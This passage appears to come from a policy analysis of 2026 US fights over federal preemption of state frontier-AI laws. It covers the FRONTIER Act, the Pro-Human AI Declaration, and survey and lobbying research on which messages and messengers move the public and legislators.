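On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement under which federal law would override a state law like Colorado's where the two conflicted. EPIC answered that the agency had no power to preempt state law. By the end of November, neither the FTC's theory nor the task force had led to a court ruling.

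The White House also wanted Congress to act, and in March 2026 it published a framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The framework proposed shielding developers from lawsuits and overriding state laws on their liability, without creating a new regulator, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026). The technology industry praised the framework, while EPIC called it "light on protection".

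### The case for a single national standard

Supporters of a national standard first argue that complying with separate state laws is expensive. A developer sells the same model in every state, so it could face 50 sets of definitions, deadlines and forms. Unlike Google, a startup with ten employees cannot hire lawyers for each set. A company may also find it simplest to follow the strictest law everywhere. If that law is California's, legislators there effectively make policy for people in Ohio, who cannot vote them out.

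The complaint about democracy is a good one, but the complaint about cost is weak for the three frontier laws, which are very similar and put most of their duties on large companies. A developer that meets New York's deadline for reporting incidents will also meet California's, and registering separately in two states is a small expense for a large developer. Laws on hiring software or chatbots vary more and affect many smaller businesses, so the complaint about cost is stronger for those laws.

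Supporters also point to competition with China. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, said his bill for a national framework would keep the United States "the global leader in AI", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Engineers who spend time on compliance have less time to improve their models. But a strict federal law would take up their time too, so this is an argument for light regulation at both the state and federal levels. China also has its own rules for AI developers.

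National security is the best reason for a federal law. If a model could help somebody attack the power grid, the federal government could draw on classified intelligence and specialists that a state emergency office lacks. Revanur concedes that states often have less expertise than the federal government and weaker security for sensitive information from AI companies. Only the federal government could keep a dangerous model off the market nationwide.

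None of this requires Congress to block state laws before it has written a federal one, as the 2025 moratorium would have done. Revanur also argues that state laws give campaigners leverage, because Congress has to offer something stronger before they will consider giving those laws up. A supporter of preemption could answer that companies will accept a strong federal law only if it frees them from state ones. If so, a coalition that rejects every form of preemption may end up with no federal law.

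### The federal bills that divided the opposition

In June 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, offered such a bargain in a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have required transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and independent verification, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In return, it would have blocked state laws on the development of AI models for three years. IAPP noted that states could apparently still have regulated how people used AI.

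Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. In *Congress Should Do Something*, the lawyer Charlie Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed, but thought its broad preemption made it harmful overall. He wanted Congress to fix the draft and pass it.

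Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in only three areas: risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. State protections for children and laws that apply to everyone would remain in force. A cabinet secretary could restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day, according to a summary from the Office of Congresswoman Trahan (2026). The summary also lists the California, New York and Illinois frontier AI laws among those the bill would displace.

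This time the safety groups were less united. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected to the preemption and the lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations. Nat Purser, who had criticised the June draft, called the new bill "the strongest ai safety proposal to date" in a statement carried by Capitol Releases, but still asked for improvements.

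The bill could divide the wider coalition too. Parents whose state chatbot law would survive the bill had less reason to fight than in 2025. Encode had more to lose, because the bill targeted the laws Encode had worked on.

Revanur says it is "a lot easier" to rally people with different goals against a common enemy than behind a shared proposal. The record since 2025 supports her, but Congress passes so few bills that the opponents of almost any bill will look effective. The broad coalition behind the Take It Down Act is an exception, but that law dealt with one kind of abuse, and most of its supporters gave up nothing to get it. The FRONTIER Act is much harder for a coalition to agree on because it would trade state laws that some members value for federal powers that others want.

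People who favour preemption have the same problem, because in 2025 they only had to agree on a ban, but after the Senate vote they had to agree on a federal law to replace the state ones. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House was sceptical of strict requirements on companies. Senate negotiators included such requirements in a September draft, which would override state laws but give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) found that House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September.

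### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

Very different groups can also support a positive programme if they don't have to pass it into law. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, published in March 2026, is about keeping humans in charge of AI. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. It also asks for off-switches on powerful systems, legal accountability for AI companies and limits on the concentration of power.

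The coalition's website displays the logos of 42 organisations. They include the Institute for Family Studies and the Progressive Democrats of America, which disagree on most other issues, as well as the Congress of Christian Leaders, the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. They also include Parents RISE! and the Heat Initiative, which campaign on children's safety, and Pause AI and ControlAI, which campaign on the dangers of the most advanced AI systems.

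UltraViolet is the only women's group among the 42 groups, and Design It For Us is the only youth coalition. The list includes no medical association, and it does not include NOW, which had supported SB 1047. A doctor could easily support accountability for AI companies, but a medical association that mostly asks for rules on prescribing and liability might hesitate to call for a ban on superintelligence.

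Encode and ARI did not sign either, even though they do so much to organise the opposition to preemption. The Future of Life Institute, which funds Encode, did sign, so Encode does not sign everything its funders sign. Encode may have thought that calling for a ban would make it harder to negotiate with OpenAI's lobbyists, or it may have disagreed with the idea.

The declaration shows that feminists, Christian leaders and trade unions can agree on a list of aims, but they did not have to rank them. If Congress offered strong protections for children in exchange for dropping the call for a ban on superintelligence, Parents RISE! might accept, but Pause AI almost certainly would not.

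### After the 2026 midterm elections

Democrats won control of both the House and the Senate in November 2026. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) cites exit polls in which more than half of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Hickok and Rotenberg work at the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which joined Encode Justice in 2023 to object to the Senate's off-the-record meetings on AI. They want the new majority to do its work in public, which would make it easier for groups without lobbyists to take part.

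In a letter, Senator John Hickenlooper asked the candidates for Senate majority leader for a "day-one plan" on AI (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). He suggested third-party evaluation, a select committee on AI and possibly a ban on AI systems that improve themselves. The letter does not mention federal preemption of state AI laws.

On 19 November, Representative Trahan published a new summary that called for "floor preemption", which would let states keep any law more protective than the federal one. The same day, two Democrats and a Utah Republican, Celeste Maloy, released the outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act, which would set federal safety requirements for frontier AI. Sara Jacobs, one of the Democrats, called it "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy said it left room for Utah to set its own safeguards, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer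 Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

A federal minimum standard could reunite the coalition, because states could keep stronger laws. It would not satisfy companies that want one set of rules, and it could be hard to apply. For example, a federal law might require confidential audits by government experts, while a state law requires weaker audits but publishes the results. Each law would protect the public in a way the other does not, so Congress would have to say who decides which is more protective.

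The FRONTIER Act will lapse when the new Congress begins in January 2027, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Any bill Congress passes will need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto. In his March framework, Trump asked Congress to limit state AI laws.

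## What research says about messengers, frames and lobbying

In surveys, Americans say they trust doctors and nurses far more than business executives, and that they worry more about jobs and children than about extinction. Most also want AI companies to meet independent safety standards. Research on lobbying suggests that trusted messengers and public support may still not be enough to pass a law, because most attempts to change policy fail, whoever makes them.

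### Whom people trust

Gallup regularly asks Americans to rate the honesty and ethical standards of different occupations. In December 2025, 75% rated nurses high or very high and 57% rated doctors that way, according to Gallup's *Nurses Continue to Lead in Honesty and Ethics Ratings*. Labour union leaders got 27%, their best result so far. Business executives fell from 12% a year earlier to a record low. Lobbyists got 4% in the earlier survey (Gallup, 2024). A campaign may therefore do better to send a nurse to a hearing than a hired lobbyist.

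Doctors have lost some of this advantage. Their rating has fallen 20 points since its peak during the Covid-19 pandemic, and Democrats now rate them 16 points higher than Republicans do. Gallup also asked only about honesty and ethics, so the ratings don't show whether people think doctors understand AI.

AI executives are in a much worse position. A Quinnipiac University poll released on 30 September 2026 found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies (*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). YouGov polling found that three in five people in Britain dislike the big AI companies (Hale, *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*, 2026).

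Americans don't trust the government much on AI either. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that 67% had little or no confidence in it to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. This is awkward for campaigners, because most of the laws they ask for need a government office to enforce them.

*AI perceived more negatively than climate science or science in general* (2025) summarises a survey in the journal *PNAS Nexus*, which found that the public sees AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general. This gives doctors and other outsiders an opportunity to warn about AI, if people will listen to them on the subject.

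Nobody seems to have published a study that gives everyone the same warning about AI but tells some people it came from a doctor and others that it came from an engineer, a mother or a student. Without such a test, it is hard to establish whether the messenger affects how people respond. In an online experiment on AI's environmental effects, positive and negative messages changed people's views, but it made very little difference whether a scientist or a journalist delivered them.

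*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes an experiment in which AI experts read passages by different writers on AI safety. They liked the one by the computer scientist Stuart Russell best, but their opinions changed too little for the researchers to conclude that any passage had persuaded them. The passages also made different arguments, so the experts may have liked Russell's because of his reasoning rather than his reputation.

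### Who is worried

Women are more worried about AI than men are. In a survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, 68% of women and 58% of men thought AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *The gender gap in AI* (2026). More women than men expected AI to be bad for society (43% compared with 36%), and fewer expected it to be good for them personally (17% compared with 29%).

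Fewer women than men had heard a lot about AI, but almost as many used chatbots. This weakens any claim by an AI company that the difference is due to unfamiliarity. In the 2024 poll, women's support for SB 1047 was only a little higher than men's. A women's organisation that campaigns for AI rules has a slightly more receptive audience among women, but men are not against such rules.

Young people's views have changed the most. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) gives the share of each age group who are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. The latest figures come from a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults.

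| Age | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 41% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 43% | 59% |

People over 65 are still the most concerned on this measure. But when Gottfried and colleagues asked about AI's effect on society over the next 20 years, adults under 30 were the most pessimistic. In that group, 48% expected the effect to be negative, compared with 37% of people aged 50 and over. This gives some support to youth groups that present AI as a problem for the future, but it does not show that young people are thinking about catastrophe. In the June survey, 73% of adults under 30 expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 61% two years earlier, and many of them are at the age when people look for a first job.

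### Jobs and children against extinction

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested which warnings about AI would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In October 2025, 1,063 US adults each saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling message in each set.

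Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk scored lowest, though people aged 18 to 24 were a little more receptive to them and put them fourth out of six. Women and people over 65 responded especially well to messages about children.

The results for children were also the most consistent, since all three messages did well. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about losing work to AI, but they seldom saw it as a political issue and often thought it was up to them to retrain. This weakness of the jobs theme did not show in the scores, but it means a campaign about children may produce more calls to legislators, even if more people are worried about jobs.

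This method forces people to rank messages against each other, so it can't show how persuasive each one is on its own. Someone who found all 18 alarming would still have to call some of them the least compelling. Three messages are also a small sample of what a campaign could say about extinction. The researchers measured what people found compelling, but not whether anyone later signed a petition. They work for groups that campaign on AI or advise campaigns, and they argue in the same paper for a strategy based on everyday concerns. The ranking may still be right, but researchers who aren't recommending a strategy should repeat the test.

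Trippenbach and colleagues also found that online searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the extinction statement and the British government's AI safety summit in 2023. Searches rose in late August 2025, when the press reported on teenagers who had killed themselves after confiding in chatbots. In one respect this is better evidence than a survey, because people searched without being asked to.

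A longer argument about extinction may work better than a short message. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on a survey of 89 people before and after a book talk at Harvard in March 2026. People who had known little about the subject changed their views the most. But all 89 had chosen to spend an evening on the subject, which most voters would not do, and one of the researchers works for an institute that campaigns on this risk.

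Frontier laws do not cover the most persuasive subjects. This makes campaigning for the laws difficult, and it may explain why letters from parents' groups so often misdescribed the frontier bills.

### Whether catastrophe crowds out present harms

Many critics think warnings of catastrophe distract people from harms AI is already causing. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how the public discusses risk, cites an editorial in the journal *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". If the critics are right, a doctor who warns about AGI could be making it harder to regulate the software that insurers use to refuse treatment.

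Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group saw five news headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity, another saw five about its present harms, and a third saw five about its benefits. A control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing different outcomes, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

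In the first experiment, the headlines about catastrophe raised people's rating of AI's capacity to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. Their rating for immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points. These readers still considered immediate harms more likely than a catastrophe.

The one exception came in the second experiment, where people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests a few results will look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051). It disappeared in the larger third experiment.

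This is good evidence that reading about extinction does not make people stop caring about deepfakes or bias. But the critics were also worried about governments, journalists and funders, whose limited time and money make it harder for them than for a reader to attend to both kinds of risk. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

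The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further and argues that concern about one danger from AI usually adds to concern about others. California's record fits this quite well, since the state enacted a companion chatbot law and a frontier AI law, SB 53, in the same year. It might have enacted a stronger chatbot law if nobody had been working on SB 53, but Newsom vetoed the stronger chatbot bill because of its breadth, not a lack of time.

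### Whether talk of catastrophe serves the companies

Some people also suspect that AI companies benefit from frightening the public, because a product that might end the world sounds powerful, which could attract investors. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* similarly argues that wealthy groups' talk of existential risk increases investment in the digital economy while those groups ignore suffering in poorer countries. Companies might also want rules so expensive that only the largest firms can afford to follow them.

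In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies called for a pause in AI development. Fight for the Future, a digital rights group known for campaigns against AI surveillance, responded with *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026). Its director, Evan Greer, said "we can't really trust anything these self-interested billionaires say", but thought people should believe their warnings that the technology is dangerous. She wanted strict regulation that would hold companies responsible for harm they had done and prevent future harm, without undermining open-source models or entrenching the largest firms. She also wanted legislators to take advice from independent experts and affected communities.

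Greer's position is consistent, because people have reasons to believe the warning that don't depend on the executives. Campaigners who cite independent scientists still have a sound case if the executives turn out to be exaggerating. Relying mainly on Sam Altman's signature on a statement weakens that case, and is probably also poor tactics, given how few Americans trust AI executives.

The companies' behaviour only partly supports the suspicion. Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed SB 1047, the strictest of California's frontier bills, which they probably would not have done if they had wanted regulation for its own sake. OpenAI and Anthropic later supported the weaker Illinois law. The revenue threshold in the three state laws exempts small firms from most duties, so the laws do little to protect large firms from competition.

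*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, a 2024 study by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, examines industry influence in the United States through interviews with 17 AI policy experts. Fifteen described companies shaping which issues legislators consider, and 13 described direct advocacy. The experts feared that this influence would lead to weak rules, no rules, or rules that put too much emphasis on some goals. Too much talk of catastrophe could produce lopsided rules, but it seems unlikely to result in no rules. The study relied on the opinions of a small number of experts and did not measure how far companies had changed any law.

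### What money buys in lobbying

For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), one of the largest studies of lobbying in Washington, Frank Baumgartner, Jeffrey Berry and colleagues asked randomly selected lobbyists which issue they had worked on most recently. They chose issues this way because most lobbying is about things that few people have heard of, so research on famous political fights can give a misleading impression. They followed the resulting 98 issues for about four years and interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials.

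Policy did not change on about six in ten of the issues, but when it did change, it often changed a great deal. The side with more money won only about half the time. Having senior officials as allies predicted success much better than having more money.

The study did not conclude that money is useless. Rich and poor groups often want the same outcome, so the two sides of an issue may be more evenly matched than individual groups are. Existing policy also reflects earlier victories by the wealthy, who can often win by preventing change. The study covered only issues that somebody was lobbying on, which excluded many problems of people who cannot afford lobbyists.

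The advantage of existing policy helps to explain the AI cases. Campaigners for SB 1047 needed both houses and the governor to agree to something new, and the governor vetoed the bill. Opponents of the ten-year moratorium only had to stop Congress from acting. Now that three states have frontier laws, the same advantage protects those laws from federal preemption, even though many of the companies' lobbyists are better funded.

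The study covered Congress from 1999 to 2002, before super PACs existed, so the researchers could not have seen some of the effects that election spending by AI companies and their opponents may have. The findings also may not apply as well to state legislatures, which pass bills more readily than Congress does.

Money also influences allies in office. Revanur told 80,000 Hours that many technology lobbyists had spent five, ten or 15 years building relationships with legislators, often on subjects other than AI. She said that even a group that prepares everything well is likely "still going to get clobbered by industry". Companies that can pay the same lobbyist for that long gain relationships that are more useful than advertisements.

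Trippenbach and colleagues are more optimistic about campaigning. They cite a 2012 study by the political scientist Matt Grossmann, which found that policy histories credited nearly 300 interest groups with influencing US policy since 1945. This shows that groups can influence policy, but not how often they succeed, because historians rarely write about a group that lobbied for years and changed nothing.

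There is less research on who influenced the EU's AI Act. *AI regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2024) analysed responses to public consultations. Companies and civil society groups all supported some regulation, but companies wanted lighter rules, especially in countries with strong AI industries. The study describes each side's preferences but does not show which side got what it wanted.

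### Whether broad coalitions ask for too little

Revanur's interviewer also raised the worry that a broad coalition can only pursue the "lowest common denominator", meaning whatever its least ambitious member will accept. Revanur called this a fair concern and said Encode deals with it by setting "very clear internal bright lines" about what it will support and telling its partners when a proposal crosses one.

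Research suggests that unusual alliances can be worthwhile despite this drawback. In *Strange Bedfellows* (2017), the political scientist Robin Phinney studied the 1996 US welfare reform. Anti-abortion and feminist groups both opposed a proposal to deny extra benefits to women who had another child while on welfare. Anti-abortion groups feared that the rule would encourage abortions, and feminist groups thought it punished poor mothers. Phinney argues that such alliances show legislators that support extends beyond the usual camp, which a large group of similar organisations cannot do. Congress left the decision to the states, so the allies avoided a national rule but did not get a national ban on such rules.

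*When Diversity Works* (Junk 2019) examined lobbying on 50 issues in five European countries. Coalitions that combined business with other interests had an advantage on issues that attracted a lot of lobbying, but not on issues that attracted less. That is a reason to bring together parents, musicians and governors to lobby on federal preemption, but perhaps not on how the state should store incident reports.

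The AI cases give the objection limited support. SB 53 lost its audits because its backers had to satisfy opponents and the governor, not because a parents' group or a union disliked audits. The Pro-Human AI Declaration has very diverse supporters and still makes a strong demand, a ban on superintelligence. The objection is more convincing when a coalition has to choose between its members' priorities in a real bill, as with the FRONTIER Act.

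### From an opinion to a vote

In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% of Americans supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. None of the three state frontier laws requires companies to meet such standards, although the Illinois law includes audits. Persuading more of the public would do little to close this gap between opinion and law, since most people already agree.

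The poll question was better than many because it mentioned a drawback. People can more easily agree in general terms that AI "requires regulation", as they could in the survey for *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That survey also asked the more demanding question of whether people wanted international cooperation even if their country lost some sovereignty. But even a good question doesn't measure whether someone would vote against a legislator over the issue.

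Trippenbach and colleagues argue that when the public doesn't care much about an issue, officials and organised interests largely decide it. They describe a June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, who ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. AI has probably become more important to voters since then, as exit polls from the 2026 midterms suggest.

Opinions can also fade. Hoes and Gilardi measured people's views in the same session in which they read the headlines, while SB 53 took more than eight months to pass. To influence a bill like that, a campaign needs the people it persuades to still care months later and to tell a legislator.

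Experiments on legislators come closer to measuring whether campaigning changes votes. For *Call Your Legislator*, Bergan and Cole (2015) worked with a campaign for an anti-bullying bill in Michigan, which asked constituents to phone a randomly chosen group of legislators. The calls made a legislator about 12 percentage points more likely to support the bill. The effect might be much smaller for a bill on frontier AI, which is a less familiar subject than schools and one on which OpenAI and Google lobby. A medical association or youth group could measure the effect by choosing at random which legislators its members call first and comparing the votes.
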